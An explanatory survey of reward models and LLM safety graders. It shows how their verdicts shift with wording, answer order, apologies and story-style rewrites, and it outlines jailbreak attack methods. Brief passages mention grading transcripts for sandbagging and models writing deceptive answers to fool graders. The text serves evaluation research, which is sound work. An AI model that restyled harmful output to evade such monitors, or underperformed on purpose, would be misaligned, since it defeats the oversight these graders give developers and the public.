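Code would be the easiest place to measure how much an implicit reward depends on wording. Renaming a program's variables changes many of its tokens, and researchers could rerun its tests to confirm that it still works, rather than trust that a paraphrase has kept the original meaning.

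## Asking a language model for a verdict

An implicit reward changes with wording partly because its formula contains the probability of every token in the answer. A generative reward model avoids this by scoring a verdict on the answer instead. But the score can then also change with the wording of the question that asks for the verdict.

### Training a model to answer Yes or No

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to check solutions to reasoning problems. Their method places a fixed question $I$, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", after the problem $x$ and the solution $y$. The score is the probability that the next token is "Yes":

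$$r_{\text{gen}}(x,y) = \pi(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

Training uses the same loss as ordinary next-token prediction. With $y^+$ for a correct solution and $y^-$ for an incorrect one, it minimises the average of

$$-\ln \pi(\text{Yes} \mid x, y^+, I) \;-\; \ln \pi(\text{No} \mid x, y^-, I)$$

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss is computed for each solution separately. A model that gives the correct solution a score of 0.9 and the incorrect one 0.8 ranks them correctly but still has a large loss on the incorrect one. A score of 0.8 is therefore meant to mean the same thing on every prompt, unlike a score from a model trained only on comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also add a term that trains the model to write correct solutions, so that one model learns both to solve problems and to check solutions.

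In a second version, the model is prompted with "Let's verify step by step" and writes a rationale before it is asked about correctness. The score is again the probability of "Yes", now given the rationale as well. Different rationales can lead to different verdicts, so Zhang and colleagues normally sample 32 and average the scores.

This version learns from rationales. For the grade-school mathematics problems, a language model wrote them using a reference solution, which made errors easier to find. The researchers kept only the rationales that reached the right verdict. This filter works poorly without a reference solution, because a model that guesses gets half the verdicts right, and the bad rationales behind those verdicts pass the filter.

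The researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro write several solutions to each problem and a 9-billion-parameter reasoning verifier pick the best one. This raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73 to 93.4 per cent. Although trained only on grade-school problems, the same verifier also raised the share of competition problems solved from 28 to 44.6 per cent. Generative verifiers also did better than DPO models and than verifiers trained as classifiers, which are similar to scoring heads.

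In one problem from the paper, two streaming services normally cost 10 dollars a month each, with 20 per cent off for taking both. A wrong solution used 10 dollars as the combined price and got 8 dollars for the bundle instead of 16. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, and the reasoning verifier gave it 0.0015. However, the reasoning verifier had advantages besides the format of its score, since it learned from explanations as well as labels and used far more computation per solution.

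### Verdict probabilities and written verdicts

A developer can read the probability of "Yes" directly, or let the model write a verdict and record only that. Suppose the model gives a good answer a 0.9 probability of "Yes" and a weaker answer 0.6. The chance of ranking the good answer first, with ties counted as half, then depends on the method:

| Method | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Compare the two probabilities | 100% |
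| Record the more likely verdict on each answer | 50% |
| Sample one verdict on each answer | 65% |
| Sample 32 verdicts on each answer and compare the averages | Over 99% |

The second method gives a tie because "Yes" is the more likely verdict on both answers. If we sample one verdict for each answer, the good answer wins 36 per cent of the time, the weaker one wins 6 per cent, and the rest are ties.

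Reasoning brings some of this randomness back even if the developer reads the probability, because the rationale is a random sample. Zhang and colleagues show a solution with an arithmetic mistake to a competition problem. In the printed rationale, the model identifies the mistake and answers "No", yet the average score is 0.438. Fourteen near-certain approvals out of 32 would produce this average. If the verdicts split this way, a developer who sampled only one rationale would have a 44 per cent chance of approving the wrong solution.

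When a language model's verdict serves as a reward in training, the reward can be the verdict itself or the model's confidence in it. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses the confidence of a generative verifier, which compares answers with a reference, because a graded reward is more informative than a bare verdict and makes training more robust to noise.

### How a training step changes the verdict

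Razin and colleagues extended their analysis of training steps to generative reward models, again holding the hidden representations fixed. Let $\bar h$, $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the representations at the end of the grading question for an unseen answer, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Let $\bar\pi$, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be the corresponding next-token probabilities. One step changes the unseen answer's score by about

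$$\Delta r_{\text{gen}} \approx \eta\,\bar\pi(\text{Yes})\Big[\gamma^+ \langle \bar h, h^+\rangle + \gamma^- \langle \bar h, h^-\rangle\Big]$$

with the coefficients

$$\gamma^+ = 1 - \bar\pi(\text{Yes}) - \pi^+(\text{Yes}) + \sum_v \bar\pi(v)\,\pi^+(v)$$

$$\gamma^- = -\bar\pi(\text{No}) - \pi^-(\text{Yes}) + \sum_v \bar\pi(v)\,\pi^-(v)$$

The first coefficient always lies between 0 and 2, and the second between −2 and 1. Neither contains the probability of any token in the answers. An implicit reward model has a separate coefficient for every pair of answer tokens, but here only the probabilities of the possible verdicts matter. The answers' wording affects the change only through the representations and the verdict probabilities computed from them.

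If the model gives all its probability to "Yes" and "No", the formulas become much simpler. With $\bar p$, $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the three probabilities of "Yes",

$$\gamma^+ = 2(1-\bar p)(1-p^+), \qquad \gamma^- = -2(1-\bar p)\,p^-$$

When the model is undecided about both training answers, so that $p^+$ and $p^-$ are one half, the score changes by

$$\eta\,\bar p(1-\bar p)\,\langle \bar h,\; h^+ - h^-\rangle$$

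This is the update for a scoring head, multiplied by a positive factor. The resemblance is no accident, because the softmax over two tokens gives

$$\pi(\text{Yes} \mid x,y,I) = \sigma\big(\langle U_{\text{Yes}} - U_{\text{No}},\; h\rangle\big)$$

A generative reward model with only two possible verdicts therefore ranks answers exactly as a scoring head with weights $U_{\text{Yes}} - U_{\text{No}}$ would. It differs from an ordinary explicit reward model in its starting values, its loss, and its use of the representation at the end of the grading question. If the network represents two paraphrases similarly at that point, they get similar scores.

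The prediction is weaker when other tokens are likely, because $\gamma^-$ can then be positive. Suppose an untrained model tends to start its reply with a full sentence, so after every answer it gives "The" a probability of 0.9 and "Yes" and "No" 0.05 each. The sum in both formulas is then 0.815, so $\gamma^+$ is 1.715 and $\gamma^-$ is 0.715. Training the model to say "No" to a rejected answer makes "Yes" more likely for similar answers, because the training step shifts some probability from "The" to "Yes".

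A scoring head would have lowered the scores of those answers. The ranking can still be correct, because answers similar to the preferred one gain more than twice as much in this example. The problem should also fade as the model learns to reply with one of the two verdicts. A developer can avoid the problem by using the ratio of "Yes" to "No" as the score. With fixed representations, training on a rejected answer never raises that ratio for an answer with a similar representation.

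### Measured accuracy on reworded answers

Razin and colleagues tested generative reward models in the same experiments as the other two kinds, using Zhang's question and no reasoning. In the agree-or-disagree experiment, the generative models generalised perfectly to the paraphrased answers, as the scoring heads had. The larger experiment gave these accuracies, in per cent and averaged over six starting models:

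| Training data | Test set | Scoring head | Generative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased | 68.7 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | In French | 64.5 | 66.0 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | In Spanish | 66.2 | 67.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
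| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 78.6 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 64.5 | 74.0 |

The generative models perform similarly to the scoring heads on nearly every test set, including those where both do badly. After chat training, both score at chance on RewardBench mathematics, even though the generative models were asked about correctness. This similarity supports the theory better than a high score alone would, because the theory predicts only that the two kinds of model will behave similarly.

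The generative models lost 4.7 points under paraphrasing, compared with 6.5 for the scoring heads and 6.7 for the implicit models. Under translation they lost about 5 points, half as much as the scoring heads. The generative models are thus the least sensitive to rewording here, whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the advantage over guessing on English paraphrases. However, their scores on the reworded sets differ from those of the scoring heads by at most 2 points, which is a small difference for 200 test pairs.

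The generative models' lower accuracy on held-out chat may be due to their training loss. When both answers in a pair are good, the rejected one still gets the target "No", even though it might have been preferred to a weaker answer. A Bradley-Terry loss requires only that the preferred answer score higher. This difficulty doesn't arise when the pair is a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and the generative models did slightly better than the scoring heads on held-out RewardMATH pairs.

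Judging answers one at a time also leads to smaller reward margins. After training on mathematics, the generative models had an average margin of 0.251 on chat and code, compared with 0.755 for scoring heads and 0.604 for implicit models. Most of the spread in the generative models' scores must therefore have come from differences between prompts, which would give reinforcement learning a weak signal.

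### Wording of the grading question

Both experiments trained the model on one fixed question. Many developers skip this training and prompt an existing language model to grade answers, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. The choice of question then matters more, because the model hasn't been trained to give verdicts in response to a particular wording.

A new wording changes the representation at the end of the question. In the simplest case, this raises the log odds of "Yes" by the same amount for every answer. An increase of 0.5 turns a probability of 0.45 into 0.57 and one of 0.90 into 0.94. The ranking stays the same, but the first answer's verdict changes from "No" to "Yes". Written verdicts are therefore more sensitive to this kind of change than rankings. If the new wording affects some answers more than others, the rankings can change too.

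Rewording can have a large effect on a language model's verdicts. In *ROBORMBENCH*, rewording an instruction in the grader's input reversed many verdicts. In *reWordBench*, paraphrasing the prompts and answers lowered the generative model's accuracy by 10 points, a larger drop than one of the scoring heads had. A superficial opening to an answer can also lead some graders to approve it wrongly.

The verdict words matter because each has its own row in the unembedding matrix. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "Correct" and "Incorrect" replaces $U_{\text{Yes}} - U_{\text{No}}$ with a different direction, and an untrained model need not rank answers the same way along both. Even capital letters can make a difference, since "Yes" and "yes" are usually separate tokens:

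| Answer | "Yes" | "yes" | "No" | Total approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A score based only on "Yes" ranks A first, while a score that adds up both spellings ranks B first. Training on a single spelling, as Zhang and colleagues did, should largely remove this problem.

### Order of the answers

A grader can also compare several answers at once and pick the best, but its choice may depend on their order. Suppose the better of two answers gains 0.4 in log odds from its quality, and whichever answer comes first gains another 0.7. The grader picks the better answer with a probability of 75 per cent if that answer comes first and 43 per cent if it comes second, so in the second case the grader is more likely to pick the worse answer.

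In this example, asking in both orders and averaging the log odds cancels the effect of position and leaves the advantage of 0.4 in log odds, which is a probability of 60 per cent. Averaging the written verdicts is less informative, because the most likely verdict in one order contradicts the most likely verdict in the other, and the result is a tie.

If the correct answer always came first in a test, a grader that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. With four answers in random order, it would score 25 per cent. Shuffling removes this advantage, but an individual verdict can still depend on the order in which the grader saw the answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shuffles four answers and averages three runs. It also tries to improve the grader's instructions, setting aside 500 test cases for developing written guidance that can accompany the question.

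Grading each answer separately avoids order effects but makes ties more likely. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tried one prompt that asked for the best of four answers and another that asked for a rating from 1 to 10 for each answer separately. The graders often gave several answers the same rating, so the benchmark divided the point among the answers tied for first place.

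Token probabilities can break ties between written ratings. A grader might give one answer a 60 per cent chance of an 8 and a 40 per cent chance of a 9, and another answer chances of 90 and 10 per cent. The most likely written rating is 8 for both, but their expected ratings are 8.4 and 8.1.

### Generative models and scoring heads on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five of them, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. About 70 per cent of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk that a reward model was trained on them. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

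The published leaderboard lists 21 top models, 6 of them generative. This selection shows accuracy in per cent, except that the last category has its own scoring rule:

| Model | Kind | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 8B | Scoring head | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit 72B | Generative | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
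| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| INF-ORM 70B | Scoring head | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |

A scoring head on an 8-billion-parameter model had the highest average, ahead of much larger generative models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher in mathematics, where solving the problem helps in checking the answers. The scoring heads were better at safety, and Skywork was far ahead of Gemini on Focus, which tests whether answers stay on topic.

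These figures come from 2025 and don't cover the stronger language models released since. They also compare finished products that differ in training data and size. For each generative model, Malik and colleagues reported whichever of the two prompts scored better on the test itself, which slightly favours these models. But providers' safety filters may have blocked some of the safety requests. The category for precise instructions has only 160 prompts, so the 4-point gap between Skywork and Gemini there could easily be due to chance.

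The Ties category comes closest to testing whether equivalent answers get similar scores. For "Name a color of the rainbow", both "red" and "green" are correct, but they differ in content, so this is not a paraphrase test. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. LMUnit scored 90.1, while the Skywork scoring heads with 3 and 4 billion parameters scored only about 67. Coarse ratings can help here because a grader that gives every correct answer a 10 has no spread among them.

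Malik and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. Across 113 reward models, the average score correlated at 0.87 with results from picking the best of 16 answers. In reinforcement learning, higher benchmark scores did not always lead to better policies. The starting policy, a Tülu model, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Training it against reasonably accurate scoring heads built on the same model or a closely related one, with similar prompts, raised the average to about 60. Scoring heads built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had higher benchmark scores, but the policies trained against them reached only 54.5 to 56.4.

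A reward model's scores may depend partly on how closely an answer's phrasing matches that of its base model. Malik and colleagues found that scoring heads slightly favour answers written by the language model they started from, or by its close relatives. They could not equalise the quality of the answers, so they compared how different reward models ranked the same ones. Earlier research found a similar preference in language models used as judges, so their verdicts can also depend on which model wrote the answer.

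## How an answer's style changes a safety grader's label

Researchers who test whether a language model helps with harmful requests can't read every answer, so they usually have another language model label the answers. This safety grader works much like a generative reward model, except that its labels go into a published result. If the labels depend on style, one model can look safer than another just because it writes differently.

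### From request to label

A typical test starts with a list of harmful requests. The tester may use an attack method to rewrite each request so that the model is less likely to refuse. After the model answers, the grader receives the original request, the answer and written criteria, and returns a label. The test result is the share of answers labelled harmful, which is called the attack success rate if the tester used an attack.

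*SafeStart* (2026) studied whether running language models with less computation makes them less safe. It gave the grader Llama Guard 3 the first 1,024 tokens of each answer and counted the answer as harmful if the grader's output began with "unsafe". Another grader, from the HarmBench test, received only 512 tokens and had to output "yes" for the answer to count as harmful. The cut-off alone can let style affect the label, because a long-winded answer may not reach its harmful content before the grader's input ends.

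Safety tests differ in what they count as harmful. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used collection of harmful requests, counts an answer as harmful if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked. The answer still counts if it includes warnings or mistakes, such as errors in malicious code. Answers that only discuss the requested act, or that are harmful in an unrelated way, don't count.

Other graders apply a general content policy. The policy in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), written for the first version of that grader, treats even a sympathetic reply to a suicidal user as a violation if it doesn't link to health resources. Two graders can therefore label the same answer differently and both be correct by their own criteria.

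### How developers validated their graders

The HarmBench grader is a classifier made by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B. Its developers collected human labels for about 600 answers and adjusted GPT-4's instructions until GPT-4's labels matched the human ones well. They then had GPT-4 label 10,000 to 15,000 answers at a time, trained Llama 2 on the cases where the two models disagreed, and repeated this 15 times. The finished grader agreed with the human labels on 93.2 per cent of the answers, compared with 88.4 per cent for GPT-4 with instructions from earlier work and 66.9 per cent for Llama Guard.

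The 93.2 per cent is probably optimistic, because the team had already used the same human labels to adjust GPT-4 and to track the classifier's progress. Llama Guard's low figure partly reflects its different policy. In one extra check, the answers were harmful but didn't do what the request asked, so the correct label under HarmBench's criteria was "harmless". Llama Guard got 72.8 per cent of these right, although its developers built it to flag harmful content of any kind.

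Llama Guard is a guard model, built mainly to screen messages in a chat product. Inan and colleagues put the content policy into the model's input and trained it to output "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, whose probability serves as a score. Specialists at Meta labelled nearly 14,000 prompts and answers, and the team held back a quarter of them for testing. Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.953 on the held-out answers, where 1 is perfect. AUPRC averages the grader's precision, the share of answers it labels harmful that people also find harmful, over all score thresholds.

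This check used only answers written by an internal version of Llama, so it doesn't show how well the grader handles other models' phrasing. It also measured AUPRC, which depends only on the order of the scores. A safety test needs a fixed threshold, and a grader that orders answers well can still have a threshold that is too high or too low.

Testers can also have an ordinary chat model grade answers using a rubric (written grading instructions). This requires no training, but testers need to check each new rubric against human labels. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found that rewording the rubric changed the share of answers labelled harmful by up to 24.2 percentage points. The study had no human labels to determine which wording was most accurate.

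### Graders in laboratories' system cards

AI companies also use model graders in the tests they report in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. According to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a review in the newsletter thezvi, a researcher manually followed up on every transcript with a nonzero sandbagging score or a high enough score for other concerns.

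This kind of follow-up catches false positives. To estimate how many cases the grader missed, someone would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

Harmful answers that a grader misses matter because reported failure rates are now so low. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a LessWrong post about an earlier model, reports that the model scored 99.78 per cent on harmful requests, a failure rate of 0.22 per cent. If the grader missed a third of the harmful answers, the true failure rate would be 0.33 per cent. The same model refused 0.23 per cent of benign requests, compared with 0.05 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grading errors on one answer in 500 could produce a difference of that size.

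OpenAI cautioned in a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. Similarly, a grader that made no mistakes on the answers its developers checked may still make mistakes on answers written in another style.

### The same answers as lists, news and stories

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 answers from JailbreakBench, a public collection for studying attacks on language models. Three people had judged the answers by majority vote, labelling 50 harmful and 50 harmless. Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, rewrote each answer three times, as a bulleted list, a formal news text and a story, with instructions to keep the meaning, keywords and information. People who could not see the original labels then labelled the rewrites, and their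 labels matched the originals for all of the lists and stories and for 99 per cent of the news texts.

The team ran four graders on each version. In every cell of this table, the first number is the false negative rate (the share of harmful answers labelled harmless) and the second is the false positive rate (the share of harmless answers labelled harmful):

| Grader | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
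|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.10 | 0.52 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.04 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.18 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.06 |

The graders differed in accuracy even on the answers in their original form. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful ones. The HarmBench grader was 83 per cent accurate, ten points below its agreement with human labels in its developers' own test.

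Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four graders. Stories had the largest effect, tripling the HarmBench grader's false negative rate from 0.12 to 0.36 and raising ShieldGemma's from 0.50 to 0.70. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, missed fewer harmful stories but labelled more harmless ones as harmful.

With 50 harmful answers, the HarmBench grader's increase of 0.24 in false negative rate amounts to twelve answers. That number is small, but the increase is unlikely to be chance. The grader missed 6 of the original answers and 18 of the stories, so at most it newly missed 18 answers and newly caught 6. Even then, if changes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. WildGuard's increase amounts to five answers and could more easily be chance.

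Eiras and colleagues also tested the four graders on answers altered to mislead them, and each grader missed more harmful answers under at least one kind of alteration.

### Is a harmful story still harmful?

The human labels are the main reason to count the HarmBench grader's extra misses as errors. But a yes-or-no label can stay the same while the degree of harm changes. A clear list of steps and a story that mentions the same steps may both be labeled harmful, even if the story is harder to use. The published example of a story keeps the methods named in the original answer but adds so much imagery that it reads more like a description of wrongdoing than a guide to it.

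The HarmBench criteria exclude answers that discuss an act without doing what the request asked. A grader trained on these criteria might therefore label some stories harmless because they only depict the act. If so, part of the increase comes from the grader using different criteria from the people who labelled the data. Asking people to label the stories under HarmBench's own criteria would settle this.

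Either way, this is a problem for testers who want to know how often a model gives harmful answers by some definition, because the definition the grader applies depends on the form of the answer.

### What a tester would report

Suppose that a share $s$ of a model's answers is truly harmful. With FNR and FPR for the false negative and false positive rates, the grader will on average report

$$\text{reported share} = s\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-s)\,\text{FPR}$$

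Suppose half of a model's answers are harmful. If it writes in the original style, the HarmBench grader labels 55 per cent of its answers harmful (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.22). If it writes stories, the grader labels 39 per cent harmful (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.14). The change in style would make the model look 16 percentage points safer, even though the human labels stayed the same.

The gap depends on how many of the model's answers are harmful, ranging from 8 points if none are to 24 points if all are. At the measured error rates, a model that writes stories could give harmful answers to 82 per cent of requests and still get the same reported result as a model that writes plainly and gives harmful answers to 50 per cent.

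A grader can get the overall share of harmful answers nearly right while mislabelling many individual answers. The HarmBench grader labelled 48 per cent of the news texts harmful, which is closer to the true 50 per cent than its 55 per cent for the originals. But it got 22 of the 100 news texts wrong, compared with 17 errors on the originals. Its total for the news texts was close because the 10 harmless answers it flagged offset most of the 12 harmful ones it missed.

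Most models don't answer harmful requests with stories, so the story results are more a stress test than a prediction of how graders will perform in practice. Jailbreak attacks can distort answers in other ways, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders often perform near chance on those answers.

### Labels, rankings and reward models

Razin's finding that implicit reward models rank reworded answers poorly doesn't automatically apply to the graders in this experiment, because they score a verdict on the answer, as generative reward models do. Generative reward models were the least sensitive to English paraphrases in Razin's experiments.

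Safety graders, like reward models, can learn superficial cues from their training data. If most harmful answers in the data are direct instructions and most harmless ones are refusals, a grader may come to rely partly on whether an answer sounds like an instruction or a refusal. Explicit reward models learn to favour long answers in much the same way.

As with a reworded grading question, a change of style that shifts every score by the same amount can change the labels without changing the ranking. The published error rates allow a rough estimate of how much the stories affected each. Assume that the scores of harmful and harmless answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, and the ranking accuracy are then

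$$d = \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FNR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}), \qquad \text{ranking accuracy} = \Phi\big(d/\sqrt{2}\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Ranking accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The results, in per cent, are:

| Grader | Labelled harmful, original → story | Estimated ranking accuracy, original → story |
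|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 55 → 39 | 92 → 85 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 30 → 17 | 82 → 81 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54 → 58 | 98 → 98 |
| WildGuard | 55 → 47 | 99 → 97 |

ShieldGemma's ranking accuracy barely changes in this estimate. The stories seem to have lowered its scores for harmful and harmless answers alike, so it would have picked the safer of two stories about as accurately as the safer of two original answers. With a fixed threshold, though, it reported 13 points less harm. The HarmBench grader got worse at both ranking and labeling, so moving its threshold would only partly fix its labels.

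These estimates depend on the assumed bell curves, and those for Llama Guard and WildGuard are based on very few errors. Measuring ranking accuracy directly would only require recording the probability of each verdict along with the label.

### Adding a tone without changing the answer

Rewriting an answer to change its style may also change its content. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this by leaving the answers untouched and adding fixed text before or after them. They tested eight graders on 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals. They also had most of the graders label the same input repeatedly, to measure how often the label changed when the text stayed the same.

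Adding text that changed only an answer's tone had little effect on most of the graders. On average, it reversed at most 2.1 per cent of a grader's correct verdicts, although the most effective single text reversed 4.8 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini with a general rubric and Llama Guard 4 were the most affected, with average reversal rates four to five times their normal rates of inconsistency. Text that also made a new claim reversed about three times as many of their verdicts as text that changed only the tone. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b showed no effect beyond its normal inconsistency.

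Tone has a much smaller effect than stories had on the HarmBench grader. That makes sense, because a story changes every sentence, while an added remark leaves the harmful passage unchanged. The two studies also used different answers, and Zhou and colleagues included newer graders, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Choosing the safer of two answers

In some safety tests, the grader picks the safer of two answers instead of labelling each one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, examined 11 language models in this role. They used 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and three other areas, with human judgements on which answer was safer. The graders could choose either answer or call a tie.

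The researchers changed the answers in ways that shouldn't affect safety. They put an apology at the start, added a fake source, added a closing offer of further help, or had a language model reword the answer at greater length. They also swapped the order of the two answers. They then ran two tests:

1. The grader compared an answer with the altered version of itself, where the correct verdict is a tie. The result is the percentage of comparisons the altered version won minus the percentage it lost.
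2. The grader compared answers from two different models, before and after the researchers altered all the answers of one model. The result is the change in that model's win rate.

Apologies had by far the largest effect in the first test, with a result of up to 98 per cent. This selection of graders gives results in percentage points for the apology and order tests, where a positive number means a preference for the apology or for whichever answer came first:

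| Grader | Agreement with people | Apology, same answer | Apology, two models | Order, two models | Verdicts changed on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 | −4 | 5.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | +67 | +10 | −29 | 0.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 | +18 | 4.2% |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 | 0 | 1.6% |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 | +13 | 0.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version of an otherwise identical answer 98 per cent of the time, but the same apology changed a model's win rate by only 15 points. One modest bias can explain both results. Even a slight preference for apologies decides nearly every comparison between answers with the same content, but when the content differs, it changes the verdict only in pairs that were already close. The 98 per cent therefore measures how consistent the bias is. The 15 points are a better guide to how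 much it would distort a real comparison, and they are still a large change when two models are about equally safe.

Rewording the answers at greater length, the closest of these changes to a plain paraphrase, changed win rates by at most 2 points. Adding fake sources lowered them by up to 8 points, and ending with an offer of help hardly affected them. For most graders, the order of the answers or a stock phrase associated with refusals mattered much more than general wording.

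The researchers assumed the alterations left safety unchanged and didn't ask people to judge the altered pairs. This seems reasonable for an apology followed by the same harmful text, but the relabelling by Eiras and colleagues is stronger evidence that a rewrite kept its label.

### Consistency and agreement with people

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also repeated the comparisons with the graders set to always choose their most likely output. Between 0 and 5.7 per cent of the verdicts still changed. Small numerical differences in how servers process batches of requests can change a verdict when the grader's probabilities for two options are nearly equal. The changes mostly cancelled out, and win rates moved by at most 0.6 points.

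The graders agreed with people on only 62 to 71 per cent of the pairs, perhaps partly because the two groups had different instructions. When two answers were equally safe, the researchers encouraged the human judges to pick the better-quality one but told the graders to call a tie. So even a grader that followed its instructions perfectly would have disagreed with people on many of those pairs.

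Agreement with people also didn't predict robustness. Command R Plus had the joint lowest agreement but was almost unaffected by apologies, while GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people more often and had the strongest bias. If nearly all the safe answers in a validation set contain an apology, a grader that relies only on apologies will agree closely with people, so validation won't reveal the problem.

### What juries of graders can fix

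Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined graders into juries that decide by majority vote. One jury had the larger model from each family, and another had the smaller ones. They chose the members of another jury (Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) for their accuracy, robustness and opposing biases. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet tended to prefer the second answer and Llama 3 70B the first.

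All three juries agreed with people on 70 or 71 per cent of the pairs, about as often as the best single grader. The jury of smaller models, at 70 per cent, did slightly better than any of its members. The jury chosen for opposing biases was the most robust, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected its verdicts.

Majority voting works well when graders make different mistakes. If three graders each get 10 per cent of the answers wrong, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on only 2.8 per cent, but it is wrong on 10 per cent if they all get the same answers wrong. Of the 11 graders, all but Command R raised a model's win rate by 1 to 15 points when its answers began with an apology, so most juries of these graders would share this bias.

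Better instructions may help more. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, instead of which answer is safer. Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach. When they gave GPT-4o-mini a stricter rubric, with instructions to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content, the largest effect of added text on its verdicts fell from about 20 per cent to 2 per cent. Their general rubric already included a warning against judging by tone, so a tester can't assume that such a warning works without checking it on restyled answers.

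## Grader errors in jailbreak tests, and how to correct for them

Jailbreak attacks rewrite harmful requests to make a refusal less likely. They often distort the answers too, leaving them garbled, evasive or full of disclaimers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tested safety graders on such answers using 6,642 human labels, and concluded that the graders do only slightly better than a coin flip on average.

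The researchers chose the labelled answers in a way that made them unusually hard to grade, so the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. If it held for jailbreak tests in general, most published attack success rates would be worthless.

### How the study worked

The researchers drew 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests at random and tested them on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five attack methods. The first sent the plain request and sampled several answers. The second searched for text to add to the request, and the third did the same with feedback from a grader. The fourth sampled a very large number of slightly altered requests, and the fifth had a second language model revise the request. The researchers then compared human labels with the verdicts of four graders from 2024 (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench grader).

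The study describes three ways jailbreak tests differ from the tests developers use to validate graders. In an attack shift, the attack distorts the answer. In a model shift, the answer comes from a model whose style the grader hasn't seen. In a data shift, the subject is harder to judge, as subtle propaganda may be compared to explicit violence. All three shifts change the content of the answers as well as the wording.

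People rated each answer from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and answers rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. The ratings measure compliance, so flawed or hedged help still counts as harmful, as it does under HarmBench's criteria. Panfilov and colleagues showed in 2025 that some models fool safety graders with deceptive answers that sound harmful.

The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired outside labellers for the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the outside assignments, they agreed with 95 per cent of the labels.

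### Accuracy near chance

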